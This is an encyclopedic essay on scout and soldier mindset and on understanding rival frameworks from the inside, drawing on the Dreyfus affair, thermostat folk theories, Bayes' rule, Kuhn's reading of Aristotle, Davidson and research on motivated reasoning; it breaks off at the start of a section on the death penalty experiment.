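# Scout mindset and the skill of understanding rival frameworks on their own terms

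## What are scout mindset, soldier mindset and a rival framework?

Scout mindset is the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were. The term comes from Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, who contrasted it with soldier mindset, the motivation to defend one's beliefs against whatever threatens them. Both terms relate to how people deal with evidence and arguments from the other side of a dispute, a wider subject in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and psychology.

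A framework is a connected set of assumptions, concepts, standards of evidence and sometimes values through which people interpret a subject. Some disputes are between whole frameworks rather than about a single fact. Judging a rival framework fairly requires knowing how its adherents see the subject, which takes more than wanting to be fair.

### Galef's definitions

In *Why you think you're right*, a talk at TEDxPSU, Galef (2016) compared two ways of thinking to the roles of soldier and scout in an army. A soldier acts to protect one side and defeat the other. A scout maps the terrain, and may hope for a bridge at a convenient spot on the river, but above all needs to know whether there is one. In the transcript of the talk, Amara's *Why you think you're right*, soldier mindset is her name for what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach shapes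 how they reason. Some ideas feel like allies and others like enemies, and people do not notice that they treat them differently. She attributed scout mindset more to feelings than to intelligence. Scouts enjoy learning something new, think it a virtue to test their own beliefs, and do not base their self-worth on being right about any particular topic.

Her book *The Scout Mindset* followed in April 2021. In Noahpinion's *Julia Galef*, an interview about the book, she defined both mindsets as motivations. The scout wants an accurate map, and the soldier wants to hold a position. This is a small but useful change from 2016, because motivated reasoning is something a person does, while a motivation can be present without distorting the conclusion. Kunda (1990), a review of the psychology of motivated reasoning, used "motivation" for any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.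 That covers both the scout's wish to reach a correct conclusion, which is an accuracy goal, and the soldier's wish to reach a particular one, which is a directional goal.

Galef told the podcast host Greenberg (2021), in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets*, that everyone is a mixture of scout and soldier, and that the mixture changes with the topic. Someone looking up the address of an appointment benefits from the right answer and has no stake in a wrong one. Politics favors soldier mindset, because agreeing with one's allies feels good immediately and a correct opinion brings the individual little direct benefit. People deciding whether to leave a partner have strong motives of both kinds and swing between them. Galef grants that soldier mindset has benefits, but she thinks people overrate them.

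She borrows her description of how soldier mindset handles individual claims from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. According to *Seeking Higher Ground*, Foley's review of the book, people who hope a claim is true ask "Can I believe this?" and look for reasons to accept it, while people who hope it is false ask "Must I believe this?" and look for reasons to reject it. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, by Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, credits the two questions to Gilovich's 1991 work and explains why the choice between them matters so much. The first standard is easy to meet because a search will turn up some support for all but the most outlandish claims. The second is hard to meet because almost any evidence can be criticized for its method, analysis or sample. A person can therefore answer each question honestly and still end up believing what they hoped was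 true.

The strict question is harmless in itself, but it causes trouble when people reserve it for unwelcome claims. Dawson and colleagues gave students a logic puzzle in which looking for counterexamples helps. When the rule under test implied their own early death, 46% of students solved it, compared with 10% when it did not.

### The Dreyfus affair

Galef uses a French spy case as her example in both the talk and the book. In 1894 officers of the general staff pieced together a torn memorandum and learned that someone in their ranks was selling military secrets to Germany. They soon suspected Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer of his rank, in an army where antisemitism was common. In the version Amara transcribes, the investigators decided that Dreyfus's handwriting matched the memorandum, although outside experts were much less sure. They searched his apartment, found nothing, and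 concluded that he had hidden the evidence. They learned from his teachers that he had studied foreign languages and had a good memory, and counted both against him. A court-martial convicted him of treason and sentenced him to life imprisonment on Devil's Island, off the coast of South America.

Colonel Georges Picquart, who also assumed that Dreyfus was guilty, became head of army intelligence in July 1895. The following March, he found a document among papers from the German embassy that pointed to another officer, Ferdinand Esterhazy, according to *Georges Picquart*, a French government biography from Chemins de mémoire. Gervais and Peretz (2019), in *Le colonel Picquart, lanceur d’alerte ou objecteur ?*, write that he noticed that Esterhazy's handwriting resembled that of the memorandum, reopened the secret file on Dreyfus, and saw that nothing in it implicated Dreyfus. In Galef's account,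 his superiors replied that a second spy must have learned to imitate Dreyfus's handwriting. Picquart lost his post, then his commission, and spent eleven months in prison. A second court-martial convicted Dreyfus again in 1899, and although the president pardoned him, France's Court of Cassation did not annul the verdict until 12 July 1906, as Yonker recounts.

Picquart disliked Jews. Galef agrees that this is bad, but says it makes what he did more admirable, since he had the same reasons for bias as his fellow officers and followed the evidence anyway.

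Historians give a more complicated account. Gervais and Peretz write that Picquart acted out of respect for the army, not to defend a persecuted man, and that after his dismissal he kept silent for nearly eight months before confiding in a lawyer friend. Some historians call this cowardice. Gervais and Peretz are more forgiving, because he never agreed to affirm Dreyfus's guilt, even when his career depended on it. This dispute is about what Picquart did with his conclusion, so it matters less to Galef's point, which is about how he reached it.

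The other officers fit her account less well. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022) quotes her view that they "had not set out to frame an innocent man", and that may well be true of the arrest. But Gervais and Peretz also record that the army passed a secret file to the judges in 1894 without the defence's knowledge, that generals later ordered Picquart to keep quiet for fear of scandal, and that the general staff went on to fabricate evidence. A forger may sincerely believe that the accused is guilty, but nobody forges a document unconsciously. The motivated reasoning Galef describes therefore explains the beginning of the affair better than its later course.

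### From a single belief to a framework

Picquart and his superiors disagreed about who wrote a memorandum. They largely shared a way of thinking, so they did not need to learn each other's. Picquart could change his mind about Dreyfus without giving up his prejudice or his loyalty to the army. Disputes between frameworks are harder, and a household thermostat illustrates why.

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two everyday theories of how a thermostat works, which Kempton inferred from interviews with Michigan residents. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace always runs at the same rate, so a very high setting makes it run longer but does not heat a cold room sooner. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water.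 Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory.

Now take the single belief that turning the dial up high warms the house faster. On its own it would be a small mistake, and one sentence would correct it. For Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton interviewed, it had plenty of company:

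- He compared the dial to a gas pedal, and named electric mixers and taps as devices of the same kind.
- He had evidence, since he remembered from childhood that the vents felt hotter at higher settings.
- He thought that a house stays at an even temperature because the occupant has found the setting at which heat comes in as fast as it escapes. On the feedback theory the thermostat does that work.
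- When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high for a while and then turn it down.

If someone tells Bill that the one belief is false, he still has the vents, the taps and the gas pedal as apparent evidence for it. A framework differs from a single belief in that its parts support one another and determine what counts as evidence and which cases count as similar.

Values also affect how people set a thermostat. Bill had what he called a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that turning the heat up high was sinful, so he sometimes set the dial to the final temperature he wanted and waited in the cold. A believer in the feedback theory would do the same, so someone who watched only how he set the dial would have wrongly concluded that he held that theory.

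A framework may not be very orderly. Kempton notes that another researcher, diSessa, saw everyday theories as loose collections of fragments. Kempton's interviews suggested more connection than that, but he conceded that people's ideas may be less consistent than the word "theory" implies. His evidence about behaviour is thin. Automatic recorders in New Jersey homes showed one household adjusting the thermostat around waking, meals and bedtime and another adjusting it nearly every hour, as the two theories would predict. But Kempton could not interview either family, and a family quarrelling over the temperature would produce much the same record as the second household.

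### Motive, understanding and revision

People often praise someone as open-minded and mean three different things by it. The first is motive, which means having an accuracy goal. The second is understanding, particularly inside understanding, the ability to state and apply a framework as its holders would, without having to accept it. The third is revision, the willingness to change one's mind when the evidence warrants it. Galef's definition of scout mindset covers the motive. She hopes revision will follow from it, and her book borrows a test of understanding from the economist Bryan Caplan, but a person could meet her definition without being able to pass that test.

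Someone can understand their opponents well and still be a soldier. A skilled propagandist may know which arguments move the other side, which words insult them and where their doubts lie, and use all of it to beat them. Galef saw something similar with the tools of reasoning. She co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on better thinking, and at first expected lessons on logic and cognitive bias to improve people's judgment. But she told Greenberg that people who know the names of the fallacies often find them only in what others write, and she came to see motivation as the bottleneck.

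Wanting the truth but failing to understand a rival framework is more common than it sounds, because it involves no bad faith. Kempton describes research by McCloskey on students who arrive in physics class with their own theory of motion, close to one that was popular before Newton. The students reinterpret the lessons to fit their theory. Their instructors usually don't know that the students hold a rival theory. Presumably most of them would like to know, but they hear familiar terms and take them in the familiar sense. A sincere scout can misread a political or scientific opponent in the same way, without feeling any resistance to the truth.

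Revision can also occur without either of the others. Galef cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compares beliefs to clothes because people choose them partly to show what sort of person they are, and change them when the fashion changes. Someone who drops an opinion as soon as their friends do is revising, but not because of evidence. A person may also want the truth, learn a rival framework thoroughly, state it to its holders' satisfaction and still reject it because the evidence favours their own view. How often people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of scout mindset. A better measure is whether they change their views as far as the evidence warrants, and there is a standard for judging this.

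### Updating by Bayes' rule

Galef recommends that people hold beliefs in degrees, so that someone is, for instance, about 80% confident in the value of a college degree. New information then calls for an "update" up or down, which Foley quotes her as calling "routine" and "low-key", in place of a confession of error. The mathematics behind the advice is Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* states in an equivalent notation:

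P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability a person gives the hypothesis before taking in the evidence, and P(H | E), the posterior, is the probability they give it afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

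The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* works through an example of a drug test. In a large population, 3% of people use heroin. The test comes out positive for 95% of users and, wrongly, for 10% of non-users. Joe, a randomly chosen member of the population, tests positive. Out of 10,000 people in this population, 300 are users, of whom 285 test positive, and 9,700 are non-users, of whom 970 test positive. Users therefore account for 285 of the 1,255 positive results, so Joe's result greatly raises the probability that he is a user, from 3% to about 23%, but he is still probably not one.

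The same calculation is quicker in odds, as in the Alignment Forum's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the drug test, the ratio is 95% divided by 10%, or 9.5. The odds that Joe used heroin rise from 3:97 to 28.5:97, which again is about 23%. If a friend of Joe's had already thought it 50% likely that he used heroin, the same result would raise the friend's estimate to about 90%. Both observers have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree because they started from different priors. Someone who thought the test was equally likely to come out positive whether or not a person used heroin would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change their estimate.

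Frameworks supply the priors and likelihoods, but the rule limits how beliefs can change whatever those numbers are. A prior must equal the average of the posteriors a person would reach after each possible result, weighted by how probable each result is. If a positive test raises the probability that Joe uses heroin, a negative one must lower it, here to about 0.2%. The officers who searched Dreyfus's apartment broke this constraint by treating the absence of incriminating papers as evidence of guilt. Finding such papers would surely have pointed to guilt, so finding none had to count toward innocence, though perhaps only slightly, since a careful spy hides papers.

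## What does it take to understand a framework from the inside?

Bayes' rule determines how far a person should change their mind, provided they know what the hypothesis means and how probable it makes the evidence. But people from different frameworks often use the same words with different meanings, so one can apply the rule to a claim the other never made. A person therefore has to understand the other framework from the inside before applying the rule. This can take a long time, even for a clever reader who wants to understand it.

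The best-known report of coming to understand a framework from the inside is by Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, a chapter by the philosopher K. Brad Wray, compares the versions Kuhn published, the first long one in 1977 and another in his 1987 paper "What Are Scientific Revolutions?". In the summer of 1947, Kuhn was preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics and read Aristotle's *Physics* to see what Galileo and Newton had started from. He wanted to know how much mechanics the Aristotelians knew and how much they left for others to discover. The answers seemed to be "very little" and "nearly everything", and much of what Aristotle did say looked plainly wrong. This puzzled Kuhn, because people had taken Aristotle's physics seriously for many centuries.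 Then, as he gazed out of the window, what he had read fit together in a new way, and "all at once Aristotle seemed a very good physicist indeed", though of a kind Kuhn had never imagined.

### How the pieces of Aristotle's physics fit together

Much of the change came from the word that translators render as "motion." Kuhn explains in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that in Aristotle's text it refers to every change that has two end points. A falling stone is in motion, and so are a child growing up, an iron bar heating and a patient recovering from an illness.

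Aristotle's definition of motion shows what difference it makes to understand a framework from the inside. Motion, he wrote, is the actualization of what exists potentially, insofar as it exists potentially. This is close to gibberish as a definition of getting from one place to another, but it is a reasonable description of an acorn turning into an oak. The acorn has the potential to be an oak, and the change lasts until that potential is fully realized.

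Other claims that had looked like separate blunders then began to support one another. Kuhn's reconstruction goes roughly like this:

1. A motion runs from one condition to another, so it has a beginning and an end. It is a change of state. For Newton, steady motion is itself a state, and a body can remain in it forever.
2. The permanent ingredients of the world are qualities, such as heat or wetness. Matter is a neutral stuff that takes them on, and a body changes by exchanging one quality for another.
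3. Position is also a quality. A stone that moves from a shelf to the floor has changed in much the way that a bar changes when it heats up.
4. Some changes come from a thing's own nature. Nobody has to force an acorn to become an oak, and nobody has to force a stone toward the center of the cosmos, which is where a stone belongs. Throwing it upward does take force.
5. Qualities exist only in matter. If position is a quality, there can be no position without matter, so an empty place is a contradiction in terms and a void is impossible.

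Aristotle had other arguments against the void, which also look better from inside his framework. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell reports one of them, that in a void there could be no difference between up and down. Aristotle held that stones fall because their natural place is below, so a stone in a void would have nowhere to fall. A modern reader who doesn't share that premise may take the argument for a quibble.

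In another argument in the *Physics*, Aristotle wrote that nobody could say why a body moving through a void should stop in one place rather than another, so it would move forever unless something more powerful got in its way. He thought this was absurd and counted it against the void. Newton made nearly the same statement his first law of motion. Both men could follow the inference, but they disagreed about whether its conclusion was a reason to reject the premise. A reader who knew only that Aristotle denied the void would miss how close he came to Newton's law and why he rejected the idea.

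### Was Kuhn's reading right?

The claim that position is a quality is the weak point in this reconstruction. In *Kuhn, Paradigms, and Aristotle's Physics* (University of Toronto Press, 2020), Christopher Byrne objects that Aristotle treats place and quality as separate categories, so calling a place a quality is a category mistake. Byrne also thinks Kuhn misunderstood the role of matter and how far Aristotle explained things by their purposes.

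If Byrne is right, Kuhn's derivation of the impossibility of a void is more Kuhn's than Aristotle's. Aristotle did reject the void, but the argument about up and down works whether or not position is a quality, so Kuhn would have been wrong about one of Aristotle's reasons. Kuhn's main discovery still holds, because Aristotle can count change of place and change of quality as two kinds of motion without making one a case of the other.

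The physicist Steven Weinberg once asked Kuhn what exactly he had suddenly understood. Weinberg reports in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* that Kuhn wrote back without answering the question, and repeated how important the experience had been to him. But a reader can feel that a text has suddenly become clear and still be wrong about part of it, and Kuhn published his accounts thirty and forty years after the event.

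Kuhn thought that some readings are more plausible and coherent than others, and hoped that in the end only one would be both. He told his students to look for the apparent absurdities in an important thinker's work and ask "how a sensible person could have written them". Once those passages make sense, he warned, other passages that the reader thought they had understood will turn out to mean something else. This is a good way to find mistakes in one's reading, but coherence alone cannot confirm the result, since Kuhn's version of Aristotle was coherent too. Readers of Aristotle can only check their interpretation against the text, whereas people who want to understand a living opponent can ask that person whether they have understood correctly.

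### Incommensurability

Kuhn called frameworks like Aristotle's and Newton's incommensurable, a word he took from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. Their ratio is the square root of 2, so no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Applied to theories, the word means that nobody could fully translate both into a common language. It doesn't follow that nobody can compare such theories, or even understand the older one, though many critics took Kuhn to be saying so. Anyone can compare the side and the diagonal as precisely as they like and find that the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long.

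The word "force" shows how translation can fail. For an Aristotelian, and according to Kuhn for children too, the standard example of forced motion is a thrown stone, while a falling stone or a spinning top moves without force. For a Newtonian, all three motions are forced. The only unforced motion in Newton's theory is in a straight line at constant speed, which people can observe directly only in interplanetary space. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to help students unlearn the older intuition.

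Students learn the Newtonian meaning of a word like "mass" from the laws that use it rather than from a definition. They meet "mass" in Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma). Their teacher presents the law as a fact about moving bodies before they fully know what mass is. The law then gives them a way to measure it, because if the same known force acts on two bodies, the one that accelerates half as much has twice the mass. Students therefore learn the word and the law together, along with "force" and "weight", from varied examples and from contrasting cases where the terms do not apply. So nobody can use one of these words to improve a sentence of Aristotle's without also bringing in Newton's laws.

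More recent authors can be misread in the same way. Max Planck's early papers on the quantum use the expression "energy element *hν*", which a modern physicist reads as an indivisible packet of energy. Kuhn argues that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental subdivision of a continuous range of energies, and that passages that had made no sense begin to make sense when read this way.

In a reply to the philosophers Richard Rorty and Hilary Putnam, published after his death, Kuhn (2014) protested that he had never applied the term "incommensurability" to whole languages, only to particular sets of interrelated terms. His claim is easier to accept for his later work than for *Structure*, where he wrote that scientists on the two sides of a revolution live in different worlds. This narrower version of incommensurability is more useful to anyone who wants to understand an opponent, because it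 implies that most of the opponent's words mean what they seem to mean and that the difficulty lies in a few interrelated terms.

### Translating a framework and learning its language

In the postscript to the second edition of *Structure*, Kuhn suggested that scientists divided by a revolution could recognize each other as members of different language communities and become translators. By 1983 he thought "translation" was the wrong word for most of what they would have to do.

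Translation in Kuhn's strict sense is nearly mechanical. The translator follows a manual that lists which words of one language can replace which words of the other without making a true sentence false. Learning a language, by contrast, is what a child does, or an anthropologist among people whose language no outsider speaks. Kuhn believed that with enough imagination and effort, a person can understand anything that speakers of another language say. But someone who has become bilingual may still be unable to express all of it in their first language.

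Kuhn used an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which things burned unusually well, and concluded that it was air with its phlogiston removed, which could therefore take up a great deal more. He named it "dephlogisticated air". A modern editor can replace this term with "oxygen" in many places and get true sentences, but has no replacement for "phlogiston" because no such substance exists. A reader of the edited text would learn which gas Priestley had produced, but could not work out why he had described it as air that lacked something.

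People can learn the same framework in different ways. Kuhn compares speakers to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates. They give different numbers for Chicago but still find the same city. By the same reasoning, an outsider doesn't need the same upbringing or training as a framework's holders to use its terms as they do.

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that a person has to learn a rival tradition as a "second first language", by using it as its speakers do rather than by matching its phrases to familiar ones. Only someone at home in both languages can tell which parts of one can't be translated into the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, his books *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) and *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1990) examine how traditions enter into judgments about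 truth and falsity.

Moral words illustrate his point well because they look easy. Aristotle held that one good day does not make a man happy, since happiness takes a complete life. His word, *eudaimonia*, is closer to "living well", and it would be odd to say that someone had lived well for a single day. His claim sounds silly if we take "happiness" to mean a pleasant mood.

Complete success by MacIntyre's standard means learning a framework as a second first language, which few people will ever do for the sake of an argument. Someone who falls short can still learn enough to stop making the worst mistakes.

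### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre argued that disputes between traditions can end even if each tradition has its own standards, because a tradition can fail by its own standards. Sometimes all its holders' efforts to solve problems they themselves acknowledge only make the confusion worse, which he called an epistemological crisis. A rival tradition may then solve the problem and explain why the older one was bound to get stuck on it. Holders of the older tradition who have learned the rival's language can see this for themselves, so they have reason to concede without first adopting the rival's standards.

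The thrown stone illustrates how this might go. Aristotelians held that a forced motion continues only while something forces it, so they had to say what pushes a stone after it leaves the hand. Aristotle said the air does. Medieval critics found that hard to believe and proposed that the thrower gives the stone an internal impetus that keeps it moving. (The physics students McCloskey studied came to class with a similar idea.) In Newton's theory, the stone keeps moving without a push, and a force is needed only to change its speed or direction. This solves the problem and also explains why it arose, since the Aristotelians were looking for a cause of the stone's continued motion, which has no cause of the sort they had in mind.

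MacIntyre's account depends on the losing side admitting that it has a problem. A tradition's holders can often blame a failure on some detail and carry on, and it is hard to say how long they can reasonably do so. The philosopher Imre Lakatos took up this question. Moral traditions may be harder to defeat in this way than traditions in physics, because they seldom face an observation as hard to explain away as the flight of a stone. Still, MacIntyre gives critics a practical reason to learn a rival framework properly. Its holders have much more reason to care about a problem they already recognize than about a failure by someone else's standards, and an outsider has to know the framework well to find such a problem. In learning it, the outsider may also discover that the rival framework has solved a problem in their own.

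### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different conceptual schemes made no sense. In the usage he attacked, a conceptual scheme is a way of organizing experience that its holders may be unable to share with outsiders. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he takes a scheme to be a language, or a set of languages that can be translated into one another, and asks what it would mean for translation to fail.

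If we could translate none of the sounds another people made, why would we call those sounds a language? Some philosophers answer that a language organizes the world or our experience of it. Davidson replies that a person can organize the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organize the closet itself and leave its contents alone. If another people's language organizes things, we have to be able to say what some of those things are, so we can translate some of the language.

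Other philosophers answer that a scheme must fit the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true. A wholly foreign scheme would then have to be largely true and yet impossible to translate. To show what is wrong with this he turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like the following for every one of its sentences:

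"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that we can't understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation, so we can't use "true but untranslatable" to recognize a scheme different from our own.

That leaves partial failure, which Davidson illustrates with two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls both have a smaller mast toward the stern, in slightly different positions. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he had a good view, the second explanation is more plausible. The listener has to work out the speaker's meaning and beliefs together, because he cannot settle either without assuming something about the other. An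 interpreter facing a complete stranger can begin only by assuming that most of what the stranger holds true is true, as far as the interpreter can tell. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thinks interpreters have no choice about it, since to understand other people "we must count them right in most matters". Interpreters can still find mistakes, provided they can explain how someone would come to make them.

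Davidson argues that once we have found most of a people's beliefs correct, we could not be in a position to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours. He also says that Kuhn is "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and that Kuhn does this in the language of people who live after it.

Kuhn has a good answer to some of this. If incommensurability affects only small groups of terms, Davidson's argument about total failure of translation does not apply to it. Their views here are also closer than their slogans suggest. Davidson allows that breakdowns in translation are intelligible when they are local enough, because successful translation around them shows where they are. Kuhn says that students need a large shared vocabulary of objects, places and times before they can learn "force" and "mass".

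The remark about Kuhn's use of modern language is harder to answer. Kuhn replies that he was teaching, not translating. When he explains Aristotle in English, he gives examples of "motion" rather than a synonym, such as the stone and the growing child, until his audience can use the word as Aristotle did. Davidson could respond that English has then acquired Aristotle's term, so translation is possible after all. Kuhn anticipated something like this, and held that speakers have to keep the added terms strictly apart from the rest of the language. They have to do so because the senses conflict. A falling stone's motion is unforced in Aristotle's sense but forced in Newton's, and a physicist who has learned both senses cannot mix them and still make predictions with either theory. So Kuhn is right that a framework can be explained in one's own language without being translatable in his strict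 sense.

He does not really answer Davidson's further point, that no evidence could force us to say Aristotle had a different concept of motion and not merely different beliefs about it. But a reader of the *Physics* can leave this question open, because they will have to revise their understanding of the words and the beliefs together either way.

Charity has its own risk for anyone who wants to understand a framework from the inside, because it involves judging other people's beliefs by one's own. In *Aristotle's Physics* (2013), the physicist Carlo Rovelli restates Aristotle's theory in modern technical terms and finds it a good approximation to Newton's for bodies moving through fluids such as air and water. For example, heavier objects sink faster in water than lighter ones of the same shape. Rovelli's defense of Aristotle is generous, but he says openly that it does not look at the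 theory from the perspective of Aristotle's own time, so readers learn where Aristotle was right but not how he thought. Someone who builds a steelman, the strongest version they can of an opposing argument, may likewise produce an argument that their opponents do not recognize as their own. Kuhn's question about how a sensible person could have written such a thing is safer because sensible people are often wrong, so answering it does not require showing that the writer was right.

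### Trying on a perspective

Two people can share a framework's vocabulary and beliefs and still see a subject differently, because different facts strike them as important. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has described this part of understanding most carefully.

Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, defines a perspective as an open-ended disposition to interpret. It inclines a person to notice certain features of a subject, explain some of them by others, and react in certain ways. Camp distinguishes prominent features, which a person quickly notices and recalls, from central ones, which explain many of the others. Barack Obama's ears may be prominent in someone's picture of him without being central to it. As a rough test of centrality, Camp asks how much of a person's thinking about the subject would have to change if they dropped the feature. Bill's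 idea that the dial controls the flow of heat was central to his thinking about his thermostat, but his puritanical feeling about high settings was not.

A perspective need not include any particular doctrine. Camp cites a 2008 Pew survey in which 51% of evangelical Christians said that belief in other religions can lead to eternal life. In a 2011 survey, 95% of evangelical leaders said this view is incompatible with being a good evangelical. On Camp's account, many of the 51% still count as evangelicals because they notice, care about and explain many of the same things as their more orthodox fellow believers. An outsider who had memorized the official doctrine would predict these people's opinions badly. In *That's All You Really Are*, Camp and Flores similarly argue that how people think about social groups does not reduce to what they believe about them.

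Because a perspective differs from a set of beliefs, a person can have one without the other. People find themselves picturing someone through a stereotype they reject. A physics student meeting Feynman diagrams for the first time may fully accept that they represent particles well and still be unable to think with them. So a person can try on a perspective without sharing its holders' beliefs, as readers of novels regularly do. Kuhn said he had not become an Aristotelian physicist but had to some extent learned to think like one.

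Camp warns that wanting to "get" another person's perspective is not enough, because people only partly control what strikes them as important. They can focus on the features that matter to the other person and entertain that person's assumptions for a while. It helps to know which features explain which. A good metaphor can also help. For example, anyone who hears that Bill thinks of the dial as a gas pedal can guess much of what he will do on a cold morning. The new way of seeing may then come suddenly, as it did for Kuhn, or gradually, or not at all.

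Camp also concedes that there is sometimes no principled way to say whether a person has only tried on a perspective or has come to hold it. This is a worry for anyone who wants to understand a view without being drawn into it. It also means that understanding a view from the inside is a matter of degree, and that the best evidence of it is how well a person predicts how the view's holders would react to cases they have not discussed.

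### A working list

Understanding a framework from the inside involves four abilities, and a person may be much better at some than at others. Someone good at all four could probably pass an ideological Turing test, which requires stating a view they reject so well that its holders accept the statement as one of their own.

- They can use its vocabulary, including the familiar words that have unfamiliar meanings. It is a start to know that Aristotle's "motion" includes recovering from an illness. It takes more to explain why a falling stone moves naturally and a rising one does not, since that requires several of his terms at once.
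- They know what its holders count as evidence, and for what. Bill's memory of the hotter vents supported the valve theory for him, while a believer in the feedback theory would have to explain it in some other way.
- They know which questions matter to its holders, and which ones the holders regard as settled or pointless. What keeps a thrown stone moving was a serious problem for Aristotelians and is not one for Newtonians. Kuhn's first questions about Aristotle were Newtonian questions, which is partly why the answers were so disappointing.
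- They can predict what would surprise a holder. In terms of Bayes' rule, they can estimate how probable an observation is on the holder's assumptions and not only on their own. A spacecraft that coasts for years with its engine off is routine to a Newtonian and would astonish an Aristotelian. This ability is the hardest of the four to fake, because a new case has no standard answer to memorize.

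## Do people bend new evidence to fit what they already believe?

People with rival frameworks often read the same study and disagree about its quality. They may have different standards of evidence, or they may want different answers. Psychologists have studied for decades how wanting a particular answer affects people's judgment of evidence. Their most famous experiment, on the death penalty, seemed to show that reading the same evidence pushes opposing camps' views further apart. Later experiments confirmed that people rate evidence more highly when they like its conclusion, but contradicted the claim that reading the evidence pushes their views apart.

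### How a wish affects reasoning

Psychologists once took it for granted that people believe some things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment on the subject could be explained without appealing to people's wishes. For example, a good student who fails an exam may blame the exam out of vanity, but years of good marks also give the student reason to suspect the exam was flawed. In her 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda tried to get past this dispute by describing how a wish could influence reasoning.

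On her account, a directional goal affects which memories and rules of inference a person uses. People who want to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their successes than their failures, then form a theory about why their personality suits academic work. Everything they recall may be true, but they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they could have justified the opposite conclusion. But they also want a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot construct one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

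The reasoning rule people use can matter as much as the memories they recall. In an experiment by Ginossar and Trope, participants read that a witness to a hit-and-run accident had identified the car as a green cab. They also learned how likely the witness was to be right, and how likely the car was to be green without the witness's report. Bayes' rule uses both numbers, but people usually ignore the second. Participants who had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer used the second number too, and gave a much lower probability that the car was green when green cabs were rare. Kunda concedes that they may have thought harder about the problem rather than looked for a convenient rule.

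Her own caffeine experiment is better evidence that wishes matter separately from prior beliefs. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, heavy and light consumers did not differ, though they had presumably heard much the same things about caffeine as the women. The women differed only when the article described the risks as serious.

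In a later study, Sherman and Kunda gave people research that linked caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths and rated the methods as less sound. But their bias had limits. Like everyone else, they still rated the research's strong points above its weak ones.

An accuracy goal can reduce such biases, but only if people have it before they see the evidence. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully if they expected to justify their judgments to others. When Tetlock told them this only after they had seen the information, it made no difference, presumably because they had already interpreted it.

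Later research supports some parts of Kunda's account better than others. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that people remember congenial information slightly better than uncongenial information, but that results vary a lot between studies and memory often plays no prominent role. This is not so surprising, since someone who wants to defend a view has good reason to remember the arguments against it. The evidence is clearest for how people evaluate information as they encounter it. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result.

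### Loyalty as a motive

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School has proposed that the wish to stay in good standing with one's own group is an especially important directional goal in politics. He calls the result identity-protective cognition. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change is barely affected by the mistake, because one person's opinions and habits have almost no effect on the climate. But a citizen who disagrees with friends and neighbors about it may lose their trust, and possibly lose work. It therefore makes sense for each individual to interpret the evidence as their group does. If everyone does so, society takes longer to agree on facts that affect everybody, which Kahan and colleagues call a "tragedy of the science communications commons".

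Galef made a similar point, that being wrong about politics does a person little harm. Kahan and colleagues add that the problem is rare because very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and people who understand science well can be expected to use that knowledge to answer such questions correctly. On this theory, bias should be strong on a few topics and close to absent on the rest.

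### The death penalty experiment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper tested whether people who disagree about the death penalty would move closer together or further apart after reading mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), and their online appendix gives the original study's procedure and figures.

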